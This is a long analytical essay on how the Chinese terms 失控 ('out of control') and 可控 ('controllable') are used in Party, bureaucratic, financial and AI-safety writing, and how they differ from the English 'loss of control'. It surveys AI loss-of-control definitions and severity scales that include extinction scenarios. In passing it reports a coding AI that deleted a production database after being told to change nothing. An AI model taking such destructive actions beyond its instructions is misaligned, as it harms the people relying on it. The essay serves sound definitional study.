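# What "out of control" (失控) and "controllable" (可控) mean in Chinese political and engineering writing, and how foreign readers misread them in AI texts

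## What the two Chinese words mean

失控 (shīkòng) is the everyday Chinese verb for going out of control, and 可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", is its usual opposite. The sentence 它已经失控了 (tā yǐjīng shīkòng le), "it has gone out of control", could naturally describe a car on ice, a rumour online or an AI system. For the car, it means that the driver can no longer steer, and for the rumour, that it is spreading faster than anyone can correct or suppress it. For the AI system, it may mean either that a program is producing nonsense or that a machine has permanently escaped human direction.

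Chinese officials and engineers used both words long before they wrote about AI, when writing about unrest, bad debt, epidemics, failing machines and dependence on foreign suppliers. The words now also appear in Chinese speeches, standards and essays on AI, usually translated as "loss of control" and "controllable". In English-language AI research, "loss of control" means the danger that humans might become unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems. Foreign readers who know only that meaning can mistake a Chinese official's remark about faulty products for a warning about human survival, and those who know only the bureaucratic uses can dismiss a warning that its writer meant literally.

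### Formation and grammar

失 means "to lose", and 控 is short for 控制 (kòngzhì), the general word for control. An online learners' entry, p8nda's *失控*, gives two meanings, "to lose control" and "to go out of control", while Chinese Notes' *失控 shīkòng* gives only the second. The subject of 失控 is usually the thing that is no longer controlled, as with "go out of control", whereas the subject of "lose control" is whoever had the control.

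The bilingual examples in iCIBA's *失控*, from a widely used Chinese dictionary site, show the subject changing from the person to the thing. The English "He lost control of his car" becomes 他的汽车失控了, "his car went out of control", where the driver appears only in the word "his". In other examples the subject is a rocket after lift-off, a skidding lorry, or a province torn by ethnic strife. One example uses 失控 for a chain of house sales that is "gummed up", or stuck, in the English version. The verb therefore seems to apply even when something has merely stopped working as it should, without running away.

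People can also be the subject of 失控. HanyuGuide's *失控* gives the example of a man who loses control when drunk, in which the controller and the controlled are the same person. Another example is 這個機器人失控了, "this robot is out of control", a stock sentence for language students that doesn't suggest catastrophe. Even the longer phrase 失去控制, "lose control", can describe the thing being controlled. *脫韁之馬*, an entry by Taiwan's Ministry of Education, explains that the idiom, "a horse that has slipped its reins", stands for an unrestrained person or a thing that has, literally, "lost control", although in the image the rider has lost control of the horse.

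A Chinese writer can say that something is 失控 without saying who lost control of it, or whether anyone ever had it. A writer who wants to be more explicit can use 失去对……的控制 ("lose control of…") or 脱离人类控制 ("slip out of human control").

可控 joins 可, "can", to the same 控. It is formed like 可靠, "reliable", and neither word specifies who does the controlling or relying. Chinese writers apply 可控 to a risk that somebody can contain and to a machine that obeys its operator. They also apply it to a technology for which the country does not depend on others, which tends to surprise English readers. A chip is "controllable" in that sense if no foreign government can cut off the supply, even if it is no easier to operate than any other chip.

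### The Tsinghua glossary

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law (not the Chinese premier of the same name), has tried to define 失控 specifically for AI in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li dated the bilingual text 28 December 2025, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) published it on its website in January 2026.

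According to Li, Chinese literature has no established definition of 失控 in the context of AI. Writers generally treat whatever falls short of control (控制) as 失控, so Li defines control first. In general Chinese usage, 控制 means mastering, dominating or holding something so that it does not go out of bounds. Drawing on a 2024 work on command and control, Li adds that control requires a clear and accurate assessment of the object and the ability to correct the process. 失控 is the loss of that ability. The object no longer develops in the expected direction, or no longer follows set rules or human wishes, and it usually behaves abnormally.

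This account has two dimensions. In the first, a person or machine fails to follow its rules or human intention. In the second, humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. Both often happen at once, as when an accelerator jams, but either can happen alone. A vending machine that hands out the wrong drink has departed from its rules, but its owner can still unplug it. An AI system might do exactly what its designers intended even though nobody could switch it off.

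Under Li's proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in accordance with the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over its operation. The definition sets no threshold of harm and does not depend on whether humans can regain control. Taken at face value, it covers a customer-service chatbot that quotes the wrong price. That is surprisingly mild given Li's reference point, a scenario of self-aware AI competing with humanity for control. The scenario comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee.

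Below the definition, Li lists two narrower uses that have little in common. "Behavioural loss of control", from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, describes an agent that leaves its preset track, with unpredictable physical consequences, because its objective function does not fit the goal, its resource management fails or it drifts as it evolves. The other use, again from TC260, refers to losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger here is that extremists might acquire that knowledge, not that an AI might escape human control.

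Li closes with two tests that courts use in international law to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. A state has "overall control" of a group if it finances, trains, equips or supports it and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. The "effective control" test applies to particular acts and requires proof that the state directly ordered them. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group.

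The analogy helps distinguish general control of a system from control of each thing the system does. A company could easily have the first without the second. An AI agent that picks its own steps towards an assigned goal might remain under its developer's overall control while few of its individual acts met the stricter test. But the analogy is limited because both tests exist to assign responsibility after the fact. With AI, people usually worry about whether anyone could have stopped the act, which is a separate question.

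### Other words that become "control"

Several Chinese words are close in meaning to 控制, and translators often render all of them as "control". They differ mostly in who does the controlling and with what attitude.

| Word | Parts | Usual force |
|---|---|---|
| 控制 (kòngzhì) | control + restrain | The general word, for machines, diseases, prices, tempers |
| 管控 (guǎnkòng) | administer + control | An authority manages and restricts something |
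| 掌控 (zhǎngkòng) | palm of the hand + control | Someone has a situation or an organisation in hand |
| 操控 (cāokòng) | handle + control | Operating a device; of people or opinion, manipulating them |

Much of this is lost in the English text of the CISS glossary. In one sentence about weapons knowledge, 管控 is translated first as "management" and then as "control". 管理, the ordinary word for management, becomes "controls" when the subject is the end use of AI. 操纵 (cāozòng), a word closely related to 操控, becomes "manipulate", so the English describes humans losing their ability to "manipulate and manage" a system, which sounds more sinister than the Chinese.

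The translation of 失控 is even looser. 人工智能失控事件, incidents of AI going out of control, becomes incidents "where AI loses control", which suggests that the AI had been in control. 失控风险, the risk of losing control, becomes "uncontrolled risks", which could mean risks of any kind that nobody has yet managed. A specialist institute made these choices when publishing its own work in two languages. Readers who rely on a news agency's translation or a machine translation should expect no better, and a conclusion that depends on the English word "control" needs checking against the original Chinese.

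### The English term is elastic too

The English term "loss of control" has no single fixed meaning. The nearest thing to an international reference is the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats unintended behaviour by present-day systems separately, under reliability. It concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, and mostly leaves aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control erodes. According to the report, experts disagree about severity.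 Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think such outcomes implausible.

Li's mispriced chatbot would not come close to meeting this definition. However, this is only one of several definitions, and its wording has changed. The 2025 edition described systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether a loss of control would count if recovery were very difficult and expensive but still possible. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

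Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They argue that loss of control in this sense has arguably happened already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude that incident because the humans easily regained control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition that includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which is close to the first half of Li's definition. The English phrase has even more varied meanings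 outside AI. In the car industry it refers to a vehicle leaving the driver's intended path, in aviation to a departure from the flight path, and in the nuclear sector either to a runaway chain reaction or to the loss of a licensed radioactive source.

Their remedy is a scale that grades events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest grade, "Deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is extinction. They used economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and set the upper limit of Deviation at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a threshold that the US government had used for national-level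 events.

To fill in the scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The cheapest costs about $30 billion, so none falls under Deviation. The pricing is rough, as the researchers admit, and extinction scenarios may be over-represented because their outcome is easy to specify. Still, the result illustrates English usage. Legal definitions may cover small failures, but writers in this field describe disasters when they give concrete examples of loss of control. 失控 carries no such expectation, and the robot in the learners' dictionary would be a Deviation at most.

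Other English-speaking analysts also grade loss of control. At Level 5 on the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is before they discuss losing it. Li does start by defining control, whatever the faults of the definition. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that it is relative. One group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, and people may lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one.

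### Four questions to put to a passage

The term has no fixed scale in either language, so a reader has to infer the scale from the passage. The questions to ask are who is in control and at what level (from Chin and colleagues), and where the case falls on the two axes that Stix and colleagues use.

1. What is out of control: a product, a crowd, a body of knowledge, an AI system?
2. Who should hold control: a driver, a company, a local government, the Party, humanity?
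3. What harm follows?
4. Can control be regained, and by whom?

In their ordinary sense, 失控 and 可控 concern a limited failure that some authority or operator should prevent or correct. For example, a car that its driver should have controlled leaves the road and injures people, and a tow truck then removes it. In the catastrophic sense, humanity has lost control of AI, nobody can direct or stop the system any longer, and the harm is on the scale of humanity as a whole.

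Many passages answer only one or two of the questions. Li's definition answers the first two but not the others, so it fits both senses. The weapons-knowledge entry shows why the questions need separate answers. The possible harm is enormous, but information is what is out of control, and the remedy is for an authority to manage it better, so large harm alone does not make a use of the word catastrophic in the sense AI researchers have in mind.

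### Set formulas and who is writing

Dictionary definitions are not enough for reading Chinese political texts, because Party and state writers use 提法 (tífǎ), fixed official wordings that they repeat exactly. A change of wording can therefore signal a change of policy. The journalist Qian Gang, in China Media Project's *Watchwords: the life of the party* (2012), calls these wordings "political signals or signposts" and says the Party never uses them carelessly. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, citing the historian Michael Schoenhals, repeats a saying among Chinese bureaucrats that a formulation one millimetre off puts the theory off by a thousand kilometres.

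Small differences in wording can matter in Party language. Party leaders used to assign markets a "fundamental role" in allocating resources, but in 2013 they changed this to a "decisive role". To an outsider, the two adjectives are nearly synonyms. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, reports that Party outlets explained the new word as a substantive correction, meant to rule out excessive state interference.

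Wang identifies a set formula by four features. It expresses a political judgement, and Party media repeat it verbatim. Its authority can be traced clearly to Party leaders or institutions. It appears in documents that the Party distributes to its organs. And it often characterises or settles a tension between two competing aims, as in the formula about an integrated approach to development and security. 失控 on its own does not meet these criteria. Any sports reporter may use it, and its presence in a speech has no significance by itself. 安全可控 (ānquán kěkòng), "safe and controllable", comes much closer to meeting them, since officials repeat it in fixed form about IT products and now about AI.

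How often a word appears in one document is poor evidence of how important it is. Wang criticises analysts who deduced the leadership's priorities from the number of times "security" appeared in the 2022 Party Congress report (91, up from 54 in the previous one). Repetition matters when it spreads across speakers and outlets, because officials show support for a leader's formula by repeating it. An official who calls for "controllable" AI may therefore be expressing a view about machines, or may be showing loyalty by repeating the approved phrase.

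The weight of a passage depends on who wrote it and where it appeared. Wang ranks collectively approved documents highest, such as Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee meetings, because the leadership has argued over their wording before publication. Speeches by the top leader also bind lower-ranking officials. Under Xi Jinping, Party rules require officials to check regulations and policy documents against authoritative statements, including Xi's speeches, so if Xi uses 失控 when discussing AI, other officials have a reason to repeat it.

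The authority of essays in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is harder to judge. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the journal as highly authoritative on the official position, with ministers, provincial leaders and the highest-ranking members of the Party among its writers. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) likewise reports that the journal's contents are generally taken as political guidelines. But an essay's authority also depends on who signed it. Wang calls an article "semi-authoritative" when an influential person publishes it without signs of institutional backing. The example is a 2015 article on the timetable for the "Chinese Dream" by Qu Qingshan, then head of the Party's history research office, who published it under his own name in a Beijing city newspaper. Such an article shows a view that insiders may hold and defend, but not that the leadership has adopted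 it. By the same reasoning, a scholar's essay in *Qiushi* carries some weight because the journal approved it for circulation, but less than a leader's speech in the same journal.

Commentaries on the website and social media accounts of the party journal *Qiushi* carry even less weight, though foreign headlines rarely make this clear. Alice Li's *As US pressure mounts, China's top party journal doubles down* reported on a commentary about trade talks posted on *Qiushi*'s account on the messaging app WeChat. The story identifies the account, but the headline attributes the view to the "top party journal". If the commentary had been about AI and human survival, a reader who saw only the headline could have mistaken an online commentator's opinion for a doctrinal statement.

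TC260's documents come from another branch of the state. The committee writes standards and guidance for the people who build, run and inspect systems, and its AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law. Because the committee does not make Party doctrine, its use of 失控 is weak evidence of what the top leadership believes. It is much better evidence of which failures Chinese specialists want companies to plan for, since the committee has to tie the word to particular risks and countermeasures in a technical document. The committee also borrows the leadership's set phrases, so 可控 in an opening statement of principles may have come from a speech. In a clause about filtering a model's output, 可控 describes something an engineer has to build.

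## Public opinion, unrest and official power out of control

In political writing, 失控 means that an authority has lost control of people, information or its own officials. Five phrases cover most uses. 舆情失控 (yúqíng shīkòng) is public opinion out of control, typically online after an incident. 局面失控 (júmiàn shīkòng), "the situation is out of control", applies to a protest or riot. 社会失控 (shèhuì shīkòng), "society is out of control", applies to disorder on a larger scale. 权力失控 (quánlì shīkòng) is official power that nobody restrains. 脱管失控 (tuōguǎn shīkòng) describes people under legal supervision, such as offenders on parole, whom their supervisors have lost track of.

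| Use | What is out of control? | Who should hold control? | What harm follows? | Who can regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 舆情失控 | The public's reaction to an incident | Local government, with help from state media | Lost trust, pressure on officials, sometimes protest | The same officials, if they answer the public |
| 局面失控, 社会失控 | A crowd, or public order generally | Police and local leaders; in a large crisis, the central leadership | Injuries, damage, laws that police cannot enforce | The authorities, on the spot or afterwards |
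| 权力失控 | An official's or a faction's use of power | Superiors and discipline inspectors | Corruption, bad decisions, disobedience | The Party, through investigation and tighter rules |
| 脱管失控 | A supervised person | The local corrections office | Possibly a new offence | The office, once it finds the person |

Officials can describe all of these situations without writing 失控. *Excerpts from Xi Jinping on Preventing Risks and Challenges and Responding to Emergencies* (2020), compiled by the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature, contains 404 passages by Xi from more than 180 speeches and other documents. The passages discussed below and the clauses from laws and local plans describe loss of control with other verbs and images. Both are good evidence of what the authorities fear losing and whom they hold responsible, but not of how often officials use the word 失控.

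### From an incident to a loss of control

Kuang and Luo (2021), in *The Nature and Governance of Online Public Opinion*, define 舆情 (public opinion) as the social and political attitude that people form when an event provokes them. Online 舆情 forms after the event has "fermented" on the internet. Unlike the public opinion that pollsters measure, 舆情 starts with an incident and usually involves an authority that has to deal with it.

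Guan, Wang and Yang (2024), in *Evolution and guidance mechanism of public opinion and emergencies*, counted keywords in Chinese and foreign studies. In the Chinese studies, "online public opinion" ranked first (2,510 occurrences), "emergency" second (1,244) and "local government" fourth (138). In the foreign studies, the keywords ranked after "public opinion" were "social media", "attitude" and "sentiment analysis".

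Kuang and Luo, who studied opinion about Covid-19, describe a public reaction that brews, breaks out, flares up repeatedly and then subsides. They connect this whole course to how well local governments responded to what the public needed.

On 25 January 2019 Xi said that a single picture or video could spread explosively within a few hours. *The Spread of Online Emergencies and Its Risk Assessment* (She and Ye, 2011) had already singled out the spreading phase as a special part of an emergency's life cycle and argued that it needed its own danger assessment.

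The reaction can then become an event in its own right. Ding and Chen (2024) mark this change by reversing two words. 事件舆情 ("event opinion") is a fast and widely shared reaction to something that has happened, while 舆情事件 (an "opinion event") is a reaction so large that it stirs strong feelings throughout society. A local government could put out a factory fire competently and still fail to handle the public reaction. By this stage, people may also be hardening one another's views. According to Kuang and Luo, online opinion tends to contain many claims with little evidence and to turn emotional quickly, and if it spreads badly, groups move to extremes and put others under pressure.

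Finally, officials begin to follow the public opinion they are supposed to guide. In a speech of 26 November 2018, which *Qiushi* published the next year, Xi complained of cadres (Party and state officials) who did not understand the internet and were 被网络舆论牵着鼻子走, "led by the nose by online opinion". If 舆情失控 (public opinion out of control) refers to any one stage, it is probably this one.

### What officials are supposed to do, and who gets the blame

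Xi set out the standard response in February 2020, at a meeting of the Party's top leaders on the epidemic. Ding and Chen quote him as telling officials to track and assess public opinion, speak up first and guide opinion in a positive direction. They think this applies to every kind of public opinion in every period, not only during epidemics, and that the other steps depend on accurate assessment.

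In an earlier speech in the 2020 collection, given on 23 October 2014, Xi argued that if the authorities did not correct false statements promptly, people would repeat them until the authorities seemed to be in the wrong. He said they should therefore 让正确的声音先入为主, "let the correct voice get in first". In February of that year he had named timing, degree and effect as the three things to judge when guiding opinion online, so a correct statement could still fail if it came too late.

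Local governments turn this into procedure. On 20 March 2023 the government of Huinan, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, issued a special plan for handling public opinion in emergencies to its villages, neighbourhood committees, enterprises and institutions. Its aim is to avoid, reduce and eliminate the negative effects of emergencies as far as possible, and the main responsibility lies with the locality. Its legal basis includes the national law on emergencies and the regulations on publishing, printing and internet information services. The inclusion of those regulations suggests that the town government was considering who may circulate information as well as its own replies.

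This work has been a profession for well over a decade. *Guangming Daily* (2012), a national newspaper, reported that a shortage of trained people had become the main bottleneck in handling online crises. That November it co-hosted a seminar on the subject, whose organisers included a centre that ran a national examination in online-opinion skills. Yu Guoming, a professor at Renmin University, told the seminar that people were learning about more than half of the events they discussed from sources other than traditional mass media, and called this a very important shift in the balance of power. The subject is now taught in university textbooks such as *Online Public Opinion Analysis and Management* (2026), edited by Hao Xiaoling, which teaches students to collect posts, analyse their sentiment, map the networks through which they spread and respond to a crisis.

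The response also covers the public's feelings. Cao and Nong (2025), in *Emotional Communication and Guidance Strategies of Mainstream Media in Sudden Public Incidents*, examined the WeChat accounts of three mainstream outlets. They found that the outlets adapted their coverage to the public's changing mood, with appeals to morality, the nation and people's livelihoods. They also found that the outlets had moved from mobilising emotion to guiding it and then to "governing" it. An outlet that expresses grief with its readers is better placed to calm them than one that only issues corrections.

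Failed responses are usually blamed on either an enemy or the official in charge. On 19 August 2013 Xi said that hostile Western forces had long hoped to use the internet to bring China down, but he has also complained about cadres led by the nose. Academic writers strongly favour the second explanation. *Research on local government's crisis decision-making*, Xiang and Zeng's case study of an incident at a middle school in Luzhou, treats the local government's ability to make a proper decision as the key to success. Kuang and Luo go further, arguing that online opinion is fundamentally a problem of government response rather than information. A county official who reports 舆情失控 to a superior may therefore be admitting a personal failure, which is one reason to expect the phrase more in warnings and post-mortems than in progress reports.

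### False, hostile or merely unmanaged?

Officials may object to what people are saying because it is false, because it is hostile, or because the authorities have no influence over it. A foreign reader who sees 舆情失控 will want to know which of these objections the writer is making.

Public opinion can be false without being out of control. Lu and Luo (2025), in *How Reversals of Online Opinion Form in Emergencies*, analysed what made online opinion reverse in 40 prominent cases from natural disasters and accidents. After natural disasters, reversals depended more on the event's impact and public attention. After accidents, authoritative bodies and opinion leaders were more likely to drive them. So a false story may collapse without the authorities ever losing control, and sometimes the authorities bring about the reversal themselves. AI-generated rumours, a concern in a 2026 *Qiushi* essay,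 add more false stories but don't change this point.

Public opinion can also get out of control when the complaints behind it are true. On 18 May 2018 Xi listed smog, foul-smelling rivers, cities ringed with rubbish and the state of the rural environment as problems that people complained about bitterly and that could even trigger social instability. He did not dispute the complaints, and the remedy was to clean up the pollution.

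Public opinion can be hostile without being out of control, though the leadership does treat some of it as an attack. On 20 May 2015 Xi equated holding the leading position in online ideology (掌控网络意识形态主导权) with guarding the state's sovereignty and political power. The verb 掌控 means to have something in hand, and its object here is the leading position, which a hostile post that few people read does not threaten. Much anger is also directed at a local office over a local grievance, and officials have channels for handling it. In an instruction of 27 January 2016 on petitions, the complaints that citizens bring to government offices, Xi told officials to resolve reasonable and lawful demands before small problems became large ones. A furious petitioner who stays within that system is still under control from the state's point of view.

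"Unmanaged" comes closest to what 失控 means for public opinion, but it is too broad, because most gossip about film stars is unmanaged and nobody would call it 失控. The word fits when some official was expected to steer the reaction and acted too late, or tried and failed. On this reading, a wave of accurate and sympathetic comment could be out of control, while a vicious rumour that the police disproved within the hour would not be.

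Kuang and Luo's argument complicates even this answer. If the root cause is the government's failure to respond to people, then 舆情失控 ("opinion out of control") wrongly locates the fault in public opinion. Either way, the term describes events from the official's side. A reader can infer from it that somebody in authority lost influence over a discussion, but not that the discussion was mistaken or dangerous.

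### Crowds and disorder

Loss of control over a situation (局面失控) is easier to recognise because it happens in the street. Chinese officials use the term "mass incident" (群体性事件) for collective protests and disturbances of many kinds. In a speech of 7 January 2014 in the collection, Xi conceded that enforcing the law during such incidents is difficult because people in the crowd are agitated, many may break the law at once, and bystanders with no stake in the dispute join in. But he insisted that the authorities must deal with the offences afterwards, and said that local leaders who failed to back strict enforcement would themselves be guilty of dereliction.

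The speech clearly describes control being lost and regained, though it does not use the word 失控. For some hours the police cannot make people obey, but they can again after the crowd has gone home. The institutions meant to hold control exist throughout, and the question is whether they will use their power once they have it back.

Xi has also spoken about where such incidents begin. On 24 May 2013, Xi described the environment as the kind of issue most likely to set off mass incidents if officials mishandled it. On 20 December 2015, Xi spoke about the growth of cities, where large numbers of migrants were arriving, and described social conflicts there as having many points of contact and a low ignition point (触点多、燃点低). In this fire-safety language, the trigger may be trivial, and the official's job is to keep it from starting an incident.

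The Hong Kong protests of 2019 are the obvious case of disorder on the scale of a whole society. On 14 November 2019 Xi said that the city's most urgent task was to "stop violence, curb disorder and restore order" (止暴制乱、恢复秩序), and he named the chief executive, the police and the courts as the ones to do it. He said that radical violence had gravely challenged the bottom line of "one country, two systems", the arrangement under which Beijing governs the city. Although the stakes were far higher than in a village protest over a landfill, "restore" implies that order can be restored, and by institutions that are still working.

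### Power that nobody restrains

An anti-corruption formula lists three failures: 权力失控、决策失误、行为失范, "power out of control, decisions in error, conduct outside the norms". Each phrase ends in a compound that begins with 失. The repetition is partly for rhythm, but it also groups 失控 with mistaken decisions and breaches of the rules. All three are faults of administration, and Party writers expect better rules and supervision to prevent them.

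In cases of 权力失控 (power out of control), the official concerned may be very much in control. A county Party secretary who appoints relatives, awards contracts and silences complaints firmly controls the county. The power is out of control only from the point of view of those who should supervise the secretary. Chin and colleagues' point that control is relative fits this use of 失控 better than it fits any other.

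On 23 October 2014, Xi complained that many Party organisations watched only for corruption. Meanwhile, he said, some officials had formed cliques, bought support, spread rumours and gone their own way while feigning obedience. Some had become 尾大不掉 ("a tail too big to wag"), an old idiom for subordinates so strong that their superiors can no longer direct them. Xi was describing 权力失控 (power out of control) without using the term, and he objected to disobedience at least as much as to corruption.

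Xi's tone becomes much sharper when the offenders are organised. On 11 January 2018 he warned that if interest groups seized the Party's power, or its leading officials became their agents, the "red" state would change colour and the people would abandon the Party. He had already said on 27 August 2014 that if the Party could not solve its own problems and let them accumulate, it would eventually be too late, and in both passages the harm is the end of Communist rule.

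Reports from the discipline system sound much calmer. In *Eradicate the Breeding Ground and Conditions for Corruption*, Zhang, writing as a senior official of the Party's discipline commission, credits the Party with an "overwhelming victory" over corruption, then proposes more of the same: stronger investigations, continued pressure, systemic disincentives and a culture of integrity. Someone in that position has reason to present power as something the Party can bring back under control. But that control depends on a higher Party body supervising each official, which is harder to arrange towards the top.

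### People who slip out of supervision

脱管 means to slip out of supervision, and 脱管失控 means that the supervisors have lost control as a result. Local justice offices use the phrase in routine paperwork. Under the Community Corrections Law, which the national legislature passed on 28 December 2019, certain offenders serve their sentences outside prison: those on parole, with suspended sentences, temporarily released from custody, or under a light penalty that restricts them without locking them up. They must 服从监督管理, "submit to supervision and management".

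Under Fujian province's detailed rules for carrying out the law, when the corrections agency delegates supervision to the township justice office, the office keeps a file on each person, keeps track of the person's activities and conduct, and gives its opinion on requests to travel or move. The province runs a single digital platform for all its corrections agencies. If a parolee stops answering the phone and nobody knows where he is, the office has lost control of him in the plainest sense, even if he has only gone to visit a cousin.

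Even so, the agencies seem to worry about it a great deal. *Excessive Formalism and Obsessive Security* (Jiang and Meng, 2025) traces the unfulfilled rehabilitation of offenders in China to these two problems in the organisation of community corrections. An office that fears losing track of offenders will put its effort into knowing where they are rather than helping them find work.

控 can take people as its object in police work too. On 21 January 2019, speaking about economic crimes with many victims, Xi told officials to 控赃控人, "control the loot and control the people", meaning to secure both the money and the suspects. Of the four political uses, this one most resembles the fear of an AI system escaping its overseers, because the person out of control has their own aims and may be hiding, although the scale is only one offender and one district office.

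### How a small risk becomes a political one

Officials may use alarming language about problems as small as a missing parolee or an angry comment thread, because Xi has taught them to see small failures as the first stage of large ones.

As early as 10 December 2013, Xi told the annual economic work conference to keep local problems from turning into risks to the whole country. His list of danger points included mass incidents as well as local debt, the housing market and shadow banking. He made the fullest early statement of this idea on 29 October 2015, at what *China Youth Daily* (2021) identifies as a full session of the Party's Central Committee. He gave five instructions in the form "do not let X evolve into Y", beginning with 不让小风险演化为大风险, "do not let small risks evolve into big risks". The other four were not to let individual risks evolve into combined ones, local risks into regional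 or systemic ones, economic risks into social and political ones, or international risks into domestic ones.

On 18 January 2016, Xi told a study session for provincial and ministerial leaders that sources of risk interact. If officials fail to prevent them in time or respond badly, he said, the risks spread (传导), pile up (叠加), change in kind (演变) and escalate (升级), eventually endangering the Party's hold on power and national security.

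In a third speech, on 29 June 2018, Xi mentioned control explicitly. He said risks that 得不到及时有效控制 ("do not come under timely and effective control") may turn into political risks. He told officials to block the channels by which a risk in one field becomes a risk in another, and to prevent "cross-infection" (交叉感染), a term borrowed from hospitals.

Xi's remarks on pollution in the collection, made on separate occasions, describe most of the steps in one such chain. In this chain, decades of fast growth leave dirty air and water. People fall ill or fear that they will, complaints increase, and a badly handled project, such as a plant making the chemical paraxylene, sets off a protest. Hostile forces then use the pollution as a pretext for attacking the system. As early as 25 April 2013, Xi called pollution a major social and political problem as well as an economic one.

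Peking University's School of Economics offers a less ideological version of this argument. It treats society as one large system, in which a natural risk such as Covid-19 can set off economic, social and political risks. After an industrial accident or a financial failure, social instability often comes from victims who receive too little compensation or receive it too late. One could check this mechanism against cases. Xi's warnings are harder to test because they give no indication of how often small risks grow into large ones, and any incident that stays small can be counted as a success for prevention.

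The doctrine spread quickly down the hierarchy. In January 2019 Xi gave another speech on major risks, which *China Daily*'s bilingual report (2019) says covered politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and Party building. On 28 May the Party committee of Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people in Shanxi province (CSIS, *How the CCP Governs*), sent every village and unit its *Niangziguan Town Program for Resolutely Waging the Tough Battle* (2019). The committee announced a "tough battle" to prevent and defuse "major risks" because that was Xi's phrase and the county had already issued its own programme.

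Grave wording therefore need not mean that the writer is frightened. The January 2019 speech was all about danger, yet CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* describes the official summary of it as optimistic about China's overall situation. Warnings can also be useful later, because a leader who warns of many things will sometimes be right, and subordinates who ignored the warning can be blamed. Center for American Progress' *Chinese President Xi Jinping's Philosophy on Risk Management*, commenting on a translated essay about Xi's approach to risk, predicted that Xi would cite such material as proof that he had foreseen an event like Covid-19. Xi did something close to that on 23 February 2020, when he reminded officials of a speech two years earlier that had listed 16 specific risks, including an infectious disease like SARS.

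The 2019 list includes science and technology, so an official who writes that a faulty algorithm could endanger social stability or national security may simply be treating it as the first stage of the same escalation, without thinking that the algorithm itself is powerful.

The most serious political loss of control would be permanent. On 11 December 2015 Xi warned against "subversive errors" on fundamental questions, which China could never undo or make good. Such a loss would rank high on both severity and persistence, the scale that Stix and colleagues use, so it hardly fits the ordinary sense of a limited failure that somebody corrects. It doesn't fit the catastrophic sense either, because the Communist Party would have lost control to other people, not to machines.

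## "The risk is controllable" in finance and epidemics

In the mid-1980s Chinese economists used 宏观失控 (hóngguān shīkòng), "macroeconomic loss of control", to mean that investment, bank credit, wages and prices were all rising faster than the central planners wanted. Writers also used 失控 for individual parts of the economy, as in 信贷失控 (xìndài shīkòng), credit out of control, and 投资规模失控 (tóuzī guīmó shīkòng), the scale of investment out of control.

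Market reforms had passed money and decisions from the planners to enterprises and local governments, which spent freely on factories, imported equipment and bonuses. Late in 1984 the state banks made matters worse by rushing to lend, because they expected their 1985 lending quotas to depend on how much they had lent in 1984. In the first three quarters of 1985, spending on capital construction was 38.6% higher than a year earlier, and retail sales were 27.2% higher. Zhang Jue (1987), in *Control and Administration of the Investment Hanger and Consuming Expansion* ("hanger" is a misprint for "hunger"), estimated that people's purchasing power exceeded the goods on sale by 153.5 billion yuan in 1984 and 260 billion in 1985.

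Much of this happened without disobedience, because banks, factories and local governments were doing what the new rules rewarded. Together they needed more than the central government could supply. The government took back some powers from mid-1985, and growth slowed markedly by the end of the year. Economists used 失控 again in the next boom, when fixed investment passed 1 trillion yuan in 1993, about four times the 1985 figure. The word kept its ordinary sense even when it described a whole national economy, since planners could still intervene to slow growth, at least for a while.

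Economic officials now seem much readier to say 可控 than 失控.

### Estimate, promise and reassurance

风险可控 (fēngxiǎn kěkòng), "the risk is controllable", and 总体可控 (zǒngtǐ kěkòng), "controllable overall", are official judgements about an existing risk. An official who uses either phrase concedes that something has gone wrong, or easily could, but claims that the authorities can keep it within bounds. The judgement concerns the authorities' capacity to manage the risk rather than its size, so a huge debt may be controllable if the state can refinance it, while a small outbreak that nobody has noticed may not be.

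总体 ("overall") weakens the claim by allowing exceptions, so an official can truthfully call banking risks controllable overall in the same week that a bank fails. Neither phrase specifies how the risks will be controlled or who will pay.

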